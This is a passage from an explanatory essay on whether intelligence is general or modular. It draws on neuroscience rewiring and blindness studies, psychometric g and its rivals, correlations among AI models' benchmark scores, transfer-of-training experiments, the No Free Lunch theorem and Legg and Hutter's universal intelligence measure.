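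In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) looked for a more specific feature of vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together, and the groups for all the different angles meet at points called pinwheels. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired and three normal ferrets and imaged their cortical activity. They also recorded from single neurons.

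Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective for particular angles as those in normal visual cortex, but their arrangement was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5. Sharma and colleagues also injected a tracer at one spot and found sideways connections from an average of 12 separate patches of cells in both rewired auditory cortex and visual cortex, but from only 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in the rewired cortex were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex. Visual input had therefore given the tissue much, but not all, of the organisation of visual cortex.

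None of this shows that the ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested that in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* by rewiring only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go one way when they saw a light on the normal side and the other way when they heard a sound, then presented a light to the rewired side. If activity in the auditory cortex always felt like sound, the ferrets should have gone the way they had learned for sounds, but they went the way they had learned for lights. Their vision through the rewired pathway was less sharp than normal.

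Damage to the usual visual pathway on the rewired side made little difference to how well a ferret detected lights. Damage to the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced its ability to detect lights but not sounds, so the ferret had been using that cortex to detect lights.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think neuroscientists have read too much into them. They say a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and affects behaviour by doing so. The ferrets detected lights, which may require only a general ability to detect signals. The test did not show that they could use the new map to tell one angle from another. Makin and Krakauer suggest that visual and auditory cortex already perform similar operations, which is also how Sur's team explained the results.

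That explanation counts against the idea that cortex can learn to do anything, but it fits Mountcastle's proposal well. If the same tissue can process either sight or sound because its basic operations suit both, at least the primary sensory areas share a common circuit. The experiments do not show whether the regions involved in planning or language share it.

### Visual cortex without vision

People born blind provide a natural version of the experiment. Early brain scans showed activity in their primary visual cortex when they read Braille or listened to complex sounds, and later studies linked activity there to their performance on language, number and memory tasks. Many blind people read Braille very well, at an average of 7.5 characters per second. Researchers suggested that visual cortex not used for vision had taken on other functions, and that this helped explain such abilities.

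To find out whether the activity matters, researchers can disrupt it with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which stimulating the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made when reading Braille. In another, stimulating the visual cortex interfered with processing the meaning of words. These results suggest that the visual cortex contributes to reading or language. In the first study, stimulation there disrupted reading more than stimulation over the area that receives touch signals from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. But the effects of the pulses also spread to other regions, so the studies don't show that the primary visual cortex itself was responsible.

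Most of the better evidence comes from visual areas beyond the primary one, which often keep their usual subject matter in blind people. One area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel models of hands. Activity in another area distinguishes between kinds of objects in much the same way when blind people hear sounds associated with the objects as when sighted people see them. These areas may be specialised for a particular subject matter more than for a particular sense.

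Sighted adults can also use visual areas to read by touch. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, adults who had learned Braille showed more activity in the visual word form area when they read with their fingers, and disrupting that area made them less accurate. The researchers concluded that the adult brain can reorganise on a large scale. Makin and Krakauer draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. They argue that the area could already process touch, because sighted people had not lost any visual input that would free it for other work. The area was still used for reading, but the words now reached it through touch.

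Experiments on deaf cats show a similar pattern. When researchers cooled an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds, cats deafened soon after birth could hardly locate visual targets on the side opposite the cooled area. Cooling the same area in hearing cats did not affect their vision. So in the deaf cats, the area still helped to locate things, but by sight instead of sound. Cooling a visual area stopped both the deaf and the hearing cats from locating visual targets, so the auditory area could not replace the visual system. Cooling the deaf cats' primary auditory cortex had no effect on the task.

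Blindness does not seem to erase a brain region's original role either. Some children born with dense cataracts have had them removed as late as age 12. They could see something immediately, and they experienced the illusion that two equal bars are unequal when placed between converging lines, like railway tracks. Some light may have reached their eyes before surgery, which would have helped their visual cortex develop. Still, if other functions had completely taken over the visual cortex, the children should not have been able to use it for sight so soon.

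### A varied set of operations

In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested that the cortex has a varied set of elementary computations, which different regions combine in different ways. This is an alternative to both a single circuit and a separate module for each job. It would make the cortex a little like a computer processor, which has a limited set of basic instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another, that can be combined to run either a spreadsheet or a chess program.

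The possible elements include sending information to one region but not another, holding it for a few seconds, and choosing the strongest of several competing signals. Another is variable binding, which links an item to a role. Someone who hears "the dog chased the cat" has to link the dog to the role of chaser, and someone who hears "the cat chased the dog" has to link the cat to that role instead. Language and planning could both use this operation even if they used different brain tissue.

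The proposal explains why regions can resemble one another without being interchangeable. But it is hard to test, because neuroscientists have not agreed on a list of elementary computations, and a long enough list could fit almost any result. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean also noted that artificial neural networks with a uniform structure had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. That was a reasonable point in 2014, but large language models, which repeat one basic layout many times, have since greatly weakened it. Their success shows that a system can do a great deal with a repeated structure, though it does not show that the brain is uniform.

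### A network for hard problems

The neuroscientist John Duncan has identified something closer to a general process in the adult brain. The multiple-demand network, a set of regions mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, including arithmetic, holding items in memory, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* notes that researchers have also linked it to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Duncan proposes that the network divides a complex task into simpler steps and brings together the information needed for each.

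*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* describes a study in which 52 people read sentences and lists of made-up words under six conditions. In some conditions they only read, while in others they also had to remember words or answer questions. The language network responded strongly to sentences in every condition. When there was a task, the multiple-demand network responded to both the sentences and the made-up words, so it seemed to be dealing with the task more than the language.

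The two networks can still work together. According to *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, the multiple-demand network joins in when people listen to speech in a noisy room, in an unfamiliar accent or in a language they do not know well. But it does not respond to every kind of mental difficulty. When someone simply listens to clear speech, an uncommon word or a complicated sentence makes the language network work harder, but not the multiple-demand network.

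Scientists have associated Broca's area, a frontal region of the brain, with speech since the nineteenth century. Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, argue that it contains two adjacent parts, one in the language network and the other in the multiple-demand network. The positions of these parts differ between people, so averaging many brains together can make it look as though a single region handles both language and general problem solving.

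The multiple-demand network only partly fits Fodor's account. It is general, as he expected reasoning to be, but it occupies identifiable brain regions, which he did not expect. It can help someone follow an accented speaker but does not replace the network that processes language, so it is not a compact general intelligence. Activity in the same region during many tasks doesn't prove that the same neurons do the same thing each time.

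### How one learning rule can produce specialists

The evidence for specialised regions and the evidence for a common circuit conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what the adult brain contains and the second is about how it developed. Two copies of the one-parameter network described earlier, which answers *w* × *x*, can show how the same learning process produces different results. Both start with *w* = 1 and use the same learning rule. The first learns from an example in which the right answer for *x* = 2 is 6, and ends with *w* close to 3. The second learns from an example in which the right answer is 10, and ends with *w* close to 5.

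Two networks with the same starting point and learning rule can be trained differently, so that one learns to triple numbers and the other to multiply them by five. Destroying either network would remove its skill and leave the other intact, a pattern called a double dissociation. A neuroscientist who studied only the trained networks would find two specialised parts, even though only their training differed.

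Brain regions differ from the start, and their early connections affect what each can easily learn, as with the reading area. A learning rule shared across regions could therefore produce a language network in roughly the same place in most people, without a separate learning mechanism for language.

Injuries around birth give some idea of how flexible this early organisation is. If a baby's left hemisphere is damaged, a language network can develop in the right one, and some of these children go on to have normal language. Makin and Krakauer point out that the corresponding areas on the right already take part in language in most people, so their role in language is not entirely new. Strokes around birth also often cause lasting problems in movement and thinking. If any piece of young cortex could learn any function, these children should generally recover better.

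Sending visual signals to the frontal cortex of a newborn animal would test how far a common learning system extends better than more scans of healthy adults, which would do little to settle the question because both views predict specialised regions. If a good visual map formed there, it would suggest that the common circuit extends well beyond the senses. Failure under otherwise similar conditions would suggest that frontal tissue is different from the start. Researchers could also test whether rewired ferrets can tell angles apart using only their auditory cortex, which would show that the new map is useful to them.

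In people born blind, the important test is whether precisely disrupting the primary visual cortex impairs grammar but not touch or hearing. If it did, it would be hard to argue that the region was performing its old function on a new input, because it doesn't normally process grammar. Studies of animals that regain a missing sense provide evidence for specialisation. When researchers gave cochlear implants to adult cats that had been deaf from birth, neurons in a higher auditory area responded to sound much as they did in hearing cats. A few also responded to vision, but the area had not become visual cortex despite years of deafness.

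## Why do people and AI models that do well on one test do well on others?

Brain scans and injuries show which regions a task depends on. Psychologists also compare many people's scores on mental tests to see which abilities tend to go together.

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and were also better on average at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among almost all mental tests, a pattern they call the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.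 Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one test that the other accounts for. At 0.45 that share is about 20 percent, so many people can still read well but calculate badly.

Spearman thought every test measured a general factor, which he called g, plus an ability specific to that test. This was too simple, because similar tests correlate more strongly than g alone would predict. Scores on two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of mentally rotating shapes.

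Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as decoding printed words. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, including reading and writing, short-term memory, and fluid reasoning (or fluid intelligence). The top level is general intelligence, or g. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

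As with g, abilities that the hierarchy groups together may not share a mechanism. For example, spelling and reading comprehension could belong to the same broad ability partly because schools teach them together.

### Defining AGI by its components

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, turns this hierarchy into a checklist for machines. It has ten components, each worth 10 points out of 100, including mathematics, visual processing, long-term memory storage, and reading and writing. Within reading and writing, recognising letters and decoding words is worth 1 point, while reading comprehension, writing, and knowledge of English usage are worth 3 points each. The sample questions include how many times "r" appears in "raspberry" and what was too large when a trophy would not fit in a suitcase.

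GPT-4 earned 6 of the 10 points for reading and writing, and GPT-5 earned all 10. GPT-5 also earned full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

The choice of components depends partly on judgement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities such as smell and touch. Burnell and colleagues don't list reading separately among their ten proposed faculties. The components also overlap. According to *A Definition of AGI*, understanding a film takes visual processing, auditory processing and working memory, so one weakness could lower several scores.

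The equal weights can also be disputed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 percent for speed and zero for storing memories. It still gets 9 points towards general intelligence for its speed, although it forgets everything between sessions. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges the problem and recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

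*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a score that penalises uneven abilities. If a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, its ordinary average is 50. Its geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30, and its harmonic mean, 2 divided by the sum of 1/90 and 1/10, is 18. Fourati's score averages over a continuous range of means, from the harmonic to the ordinary one. On this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27 percent to 7, and GPT-5 drops from 58 percent (57 in *A Definition of AGI*) to 24.

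These results depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, so he replaces each zero with one-millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Replacing its zero for memory storage with 1 percent instead would raise the mean to about 39 percent.

Some penalty for uneven abilities makes sense when one ability limits another, as decoding written words limits reading comprehension. But the right penalty depends on the task, because a system with no long-term memory could translate a letter well and still be useless for running an office.

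### Correlations without a general cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate even if there is no general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent elements, and people differ in the strength of each. A test draws on a random selection of elements, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of those elements. If one test draws on 40 elements and another on 50, which is half of the total, the second will on average include 20 of the first test's 40, and this overlap makes the scores correlate.

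Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together. If the strength of each element has a variance of 1, the covariance between the tests is 20, and their variances are 40 and 50. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r = 20 / √(40 × 50) ≈ 0.45

Human mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45. Ten tests that each drew on 45 of the 100 elements would have about the same average. If all their correlations were exactly 0.45, a single factor would capture (1 + 9 × 0.45) / 10, or about 50 percent, of the variance in their scores. A psychologist could therefore find a g factor as large as the one in human data in minds that have no general ability.

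The number of elements doesn't affect the correlation. With 10,000 elements, tests that drew on 40 and 50 percent of them would still have a correlation of 0.45. We therefore can't infer how many parts a mind has from the strength of the correlations.

Thomson's model starts with fixed elements, but abilities might also become correlated as children develop. Serpico and Frixione describe the mutualism model that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, in which separate abilities help one another to grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more from an arithmetic book. If *x* is her arithmetic and *y* is her reading, the model gives the growth rate of her arithmetic as:

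dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K) + a·m·x·y/K

Here *a* sets the speed of growth, *K* is the level her arithmetic would reach by itself, and *m* is how much reading helps. The first term makes arithmetic grow quickly and then level off near *K*. The second adds the help from reading. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, at x = K + m·y. Her reading follows the same equation, with help from arithmetic.

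Suppose *m* is 0.25 in both directions. A child whose limits would be 10 for reading and 6 for arithmetic if the two abilities developed separately ends up at about 12.3 and 9.1, because each ability raises the other. Another child has the same limit for arithmetic but a limit of 14 for reading, and her higher limit for reading raises her arithmetic to about 10.1. If the limits for the two abilities vary equally among children and are uncorrelated, the final abilities will have a correlation of 2m / (1 + m²), or about 0.47.

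*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) provides some direct evidence for this kind of growth. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners made larger gains in vocabulary. The researchers did not assign anyone to learn words, so something else, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both gains.

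Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, resembles Thomson's model, except that tests do not draw on elements at random. The theory holds that almost every test uses processes that keep a goal in mind or suppress distractions, while only some tests use processes for words or shapes. Kovács and Conway associate the widely used processes with brain regions that overlap with the multiple-demand network.

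In their theory, the widely used processes also act as bottlenecks, as decoding does in the Simple View of Reading. Someone who keeps track of a complicated question only 60 percent of the time can't succeed on more than 60 percent of such questions, even with a perfect vocabulary. This would explain why tests of unfamiliar reasoning, which rely heavily on attention and working memory, correlate especially strongly with other tests. On this account, the mind contains several general processes, and g summarises their combined effect.

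### The case for g as a cause

Few psychologists dispute that g is a good statistical summary. The argument is over whether there is also a neurocognitive g, Serpico and Frixione's term for a single property of the brain that makes people better or worse at everything. Spearman imagined it as a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen later suggested that it reflects the speed or efficiency of the brain.

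*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the evidence that makes such a property plausible. The g factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so g does not seem to depend on which tests a psychologist chooses. It predicts job performance, education and health, and researchers have reported something similar in mice. Defenders of g also point to inspection time, which is how long people need to see two lines to tell which is longer. People who need less time tend to score higher on intelligence tests, which is hard to explain by schooling or vocabulary.

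Most of this evidence also fits the rival theories. In Thomson's model, any large and varied set of tests would draw on most of the same elements, so different sets would produce nearly identical g factors. A summary can also predict outcomes without causing them. For example, a credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan because it combines many other pieces of information.

Researchers have had less success finding g in the brain. They have linked intelligence scores to processing speed, working memory, brain size and the brain's use of glucose, but Serpico and Frixione report that many of these associations are weak or have failed to replicate.

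Defenders have a better objection to mutualism. If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because improving one improves others, g should be weak in young children and grow stronger with age. Gignac reported in 2014 that it was about as strong in young children as in adults. Mutualism could still be part of the explanation if much of this improvement happens very early, or if children's abilities are already correlated when it begins. A shared influence such as health could also operate alongside all the other mechanisms.

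### Correlations among AI models

Language models offer another way to study the positive manifold, because researchers know more about how developers made them. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

The AI models' scores on different tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in their scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes another analysis with an average correlation of 0.56, so the strength of the correlation depends on which models and tests researchers choose.

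Ilić and Gignac give several reasons why the correlations they found between models' test scores may be higher than those found in people. Their tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, which reduces the effect of chance. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Models don't get tired or distracted, and the tests covered a narrower range than a full battery of human tests, with no spatial tasks. Many models on the leaderboard were also modified versions of others, and removing the closest copies does not make the rest independent.

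Psychologists' categories for human abilities did not fit the AI models well. Ilić and Gignac expected to find separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, but a statistical model with those factors failed. They had classed as reasoning a test that involved choosing the most plausible continuation of a story. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 with another reasoning test, on elementary mathematics. A second analysis found the general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge.

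Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54), especially up to about 10 billion parameters. Adding parameters can improve many abilities at once, as a general cause would, but this might be because a larger network has room for more specialised processes. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, because models may do well by having learned the relevant material instead of by solving new problems.

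Krakauer examined how the correlations have changed over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of his analyses used fewer models. Nineteen models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main set, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. This first component, which he calls G, captured 90 percent of the variation.

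Progress over time explains only part of the correlation between AI models' test scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on different tests rise together, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age among children aged 5 to 15. To remove this effect, Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict. G's share fell from 90 to 77 percent and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but all the correlations stayed positive.

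He then left out the graduate-level science benchmark and analysed models from different periods separately.

| Release period | Number of models | Variation captured by G (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64 |

Krakauer suggests that G peaked while developers were all training larger models in much the same way, and declined as they began to specialise. Some later models, for example, work through long chains of reasoning before answering. But the 64 percent figure rests on only four models, so a single unusual one could change it greatly. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variation even if the abilities were unrelated. Krakauer could not run his usual significance test on this group,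 and he found no reliable second component in the groups he could test.

The decline could also have occurred because models were approaching the maximum score on the benchmarks, which shrinks the differences among them and can weaken correlations. The middle two periods offer a somewhat better comparison, with seven models in each. Between them, G's share on all five benchmarks fell from 92 to 77 percent, but the groups are still small.

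Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing G from the scores of all 19 models. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and he concludes that getting better at one kind of task partly trades off against getting better at another. The negative average correlation is weak evidence for this, because the method nearly guarantees it. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in G, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that beats its own average on one benchmark must then fall below it on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, this alone would produce an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pattern of correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

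The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the positive manifold to put models on a single scale even when they have taken different benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores. The index is useful for following progress, but it assumes that a single scale exists.

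*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure how well a system performs across many tasks without assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the results. It reports that models with higher scores on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmarks did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This suggests that strong correlations among exam-like tests may not extend to everything people want from a model. It doesn't rule out a general factor, because voters may care about style as well as ability.

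### Does learning one thing improve another?

Researchers can test more directly whether abilities share a process by training one ability and seeing whether others improve. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on similar tasks, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks that look quite different.

Working memory seemed a good candidate for far transfer because many tasks depend on it. In a typical training task, the n-back, people watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two or three places earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that practising a version of this task improved people's scores on tests of fluid reasoning. In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of such training and found an average gain equivalent to three or four IQ points.

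Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme analysed 87 publications on working-memory training in 2016 and reached a more negative conclusion. People improved on other memory tasks, but in studies where the comparison group also did some kind of training, there was no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Such a comparison matters because people may try harder on the second test if they expect to have improved.

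Chess and music lessons also appear to do little for other abilities. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found in a 2016 analysis that children who took chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation on academic and cognitive tests, but hardly any of the studies compared chess with another engaging activity. A trial in 100 English primary schools then found that chess lessons had no effect on mathematics results a year later. Sala and Gobet analysed 54 studies of music training in 2020, covering nearly 7,000 children. The benefits for other abilities were close to zero in the studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group another activity.

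These results are a problem for the idea of a general process that people can easily train. A defender of g can reply that g is real but hard to change, like an adult's height. The results are also a problem for the simplest versions of the rival theories, because they also predict transfer. In Thomson's example, improving any element used in one test would have about an even chance of helping with the other. In the mutualism example, raising the limit for reading by 4 points raised arithmetic by about 1. The lack of far transfer makes more sense if practice mostly teaches tricks for a particular task, such as grouping the letters in an n-back series, and leaves the shared processes unchanged.

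School has larger effects. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Some of the studies used changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer, so the effect is less likely to come simply from brighter pupils choosing to stay.

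Schooling could raise IQ scores without raising g, by improving many of the skills that an IQ test adds together. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested this with data from about 1,000 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a wider set of tests at around 70. After allowing for childhood scores, the researchers found that the data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills but not g. School may therefore have broad effects because it teaches many things for many years.

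Researchers can run cleaner experiments on language models than on people, because they can train identical copies on different material. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding code to a model's initial training improved its reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8.2 percent, compared with training on text alone. Code may help because it contains long chains of steps that depend on one another, but the experiment did not identify the reason.

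Training a finished model further on mathematics has had mixed effects on its other abilities, depending partly on how the model learns. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that most of those with better mathematics did not show similar gains elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other tasks. Improvements carried over much better when copies learned by reinforcement, in which the model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

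Whether training on one task improves performance on another also depends on the second task. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on problems from six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly improved only when the models were trained on the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three fields benefited because the models' initial training had already included a lot of material from them.

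Unlike chess lessons, training on simple arcade games has raised scores in mathematics. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Yunfei Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that handles images and text to play games such as Snake. The model then did better on visual mathematics problems, although the game training included no equations or worked solutions.

But a model can improve on a test without learning a new skill. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen model rewards at random. Its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have made the model use abilities it already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Huan, Cheng and Xie's teams all ran their training experiments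 on Qwen models, so some of the transfer they found may have come from drawing out existing abilities. Random rewards could serve as a control in such experiments, much as another engaging activity does in a study of chess lessons.

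## Can one algorithm solve every kind of problem?

Training on one task sometimes improves performance on others, but such experiments can't show how general a single method could be. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method beats any other on average over every possible problem. A few years later, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that would learn to do well in a huge range of environments. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they weight problems differently.

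### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered searches with a finite number of places to look, each holding one of a finite number of values. An algorithm looks in one place at a time, using the values found so far to choose the next place. A "problem" is one way of filling all the places with values. They proved that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems after looking in the same number of places, however the values found are scored.

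The smallest example has two places, left and right. Each holds 0 or 1, and the goal is to find a 1. One algorithm looks left first and the other looks right first.

| Left | Right | Does left-first succeed at once? | Does right-first succeed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each algorithm succeeds on its first try in two of the four cases. More places would allow cleverer strategies, but these would not help, because whatever an algorithm has found so far, exactly half of the problems that fit those findings have a 1 in any given unchecked place. Even an algorithm that always moves towards lower values is, on average, as good at finding high values as one that moves towards higher values.

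Now suppose the case with 0 on the left and 1 on the right never occurs. Left-first succeeds at once in two of the remaining three cases, and right-first in only one. Left-first does better because this small world has a pattern: the right never holds a 1 unless the left does too.

Knowing that the world has some pattern isn't enough to choose an algorithm. If the missing case were 1 on the left and 0 on the right, right-first would do better instead. If the two places always matched, the pattern would be strong, but neither algorithm would do better, because each would succeed at once in one case out of two. Wolpert and Macready argue that in real problems, too, structure justifies choosing an algorithm only if the person choosing knows what the structure is and picks an algorithm that uses it.

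Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. This performance is the sum of the algorithm's scores on all the problems, with each score multiplied by the probability of that problem. If the four cases in the table have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, from top to bottom, left-first succeeds at once with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and right-first with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

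All algorithms perform equally well on average only if rearranging a problem's values among its places never changes how likely the problem is. With two places, each holding 0 or 1, "0 left, 1 right" must be as likely as "1 left, 0 right". If every problem that can occur is equally likely, 7 of the 15 possible sets of problems meet this condition, compared with 15 of 255 for three places and 31 of 65,535 for four. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* concludes that we can't expect real distributions of problems to meet it. For instance, neighbouring points on a landscape usually have similar heights, so a landscape with its heights shuffled at random is much less likely than the original.

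The theorem has other limits. Wolpert and Macready count only how many new places an algorithm checks, so one that takes a second to choose each place can score the same as one that takes a century. They also assume a finite number of places and values, which is always true on a digital computer. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result holds only in a few extreme cases that matter little in practice.

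### Does the theorem favour specialists?

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* uses the theorem as a reason to doubt that general intelligence is compact. It suggests that the less exploitable structure the world has, the more a general intelligence will have to consist of many narrow processes. But an ensemble of narrow processes, together with whatever chooses among them, is also an algorithm, so on average over all possible problems it does no better than a single process. It gains an advantage only when the problems have patterns it can use to choose the right process for each one.

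A commenter on the essay also questioned the link between the amount of structure and the number of processes. If the task is to find the highest point on a broad, smooth hill covered in random bumps, the bumps limit how well any method can do, but the best one may be a simple procedure that estimates the hill's shape. If the landscape is instead a flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes, someone who knows where the spikes are can do extremely well, but has to learn about each one separately. The plain has more structure to exploit yet requires more specialised knowledge, so the kind of structure matters as well as the amount.

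Some real-world structure seems to be common to many fields. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real datasets compress well, while nearly all the data in the theorem's uniform average would not, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. The paper also reports that neural networks favour simple patterns, and that this preference helps networks designed for images even with tables of quite different data. This is evidence that one learning method can serve many fields, though it doesn't show that the method would produce the same mechanism for each.

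An example from Wolpert shows how little the uniform average resembles ordinary life. Two scientists test the same collection of learning algorithms on data held back from training. One then uses the algorithm that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. On average over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first. Nobody would choose an algorithm her way, because everyone assumes that past success is some guide to future success, although Wolpert says that no one has stated this assumption precisely. Anyone who gave up on general learners because of the theorem would have the same reason to give up on learning from experience.

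### Measuring intelligence across all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that covers every environment a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Their formula is:

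Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means the sum over all environments.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one-millionth. Suppose a specialist earns the full reward in one 20-bit environment and nothing anywhere else, while a weak generalist earns a tenth of the full reward in a 10-bit environment. The generalist's score from that environment alone is about a hundred times the specialist's total.

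For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very simple learner. The learner records which actions have led to rewards after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random action the other 10 percent. It would play chess very badly, but it could pick up simple patterns in many environments where Deep Blue could do nothing.

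There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, which rewards people for choosing the simpler rule.

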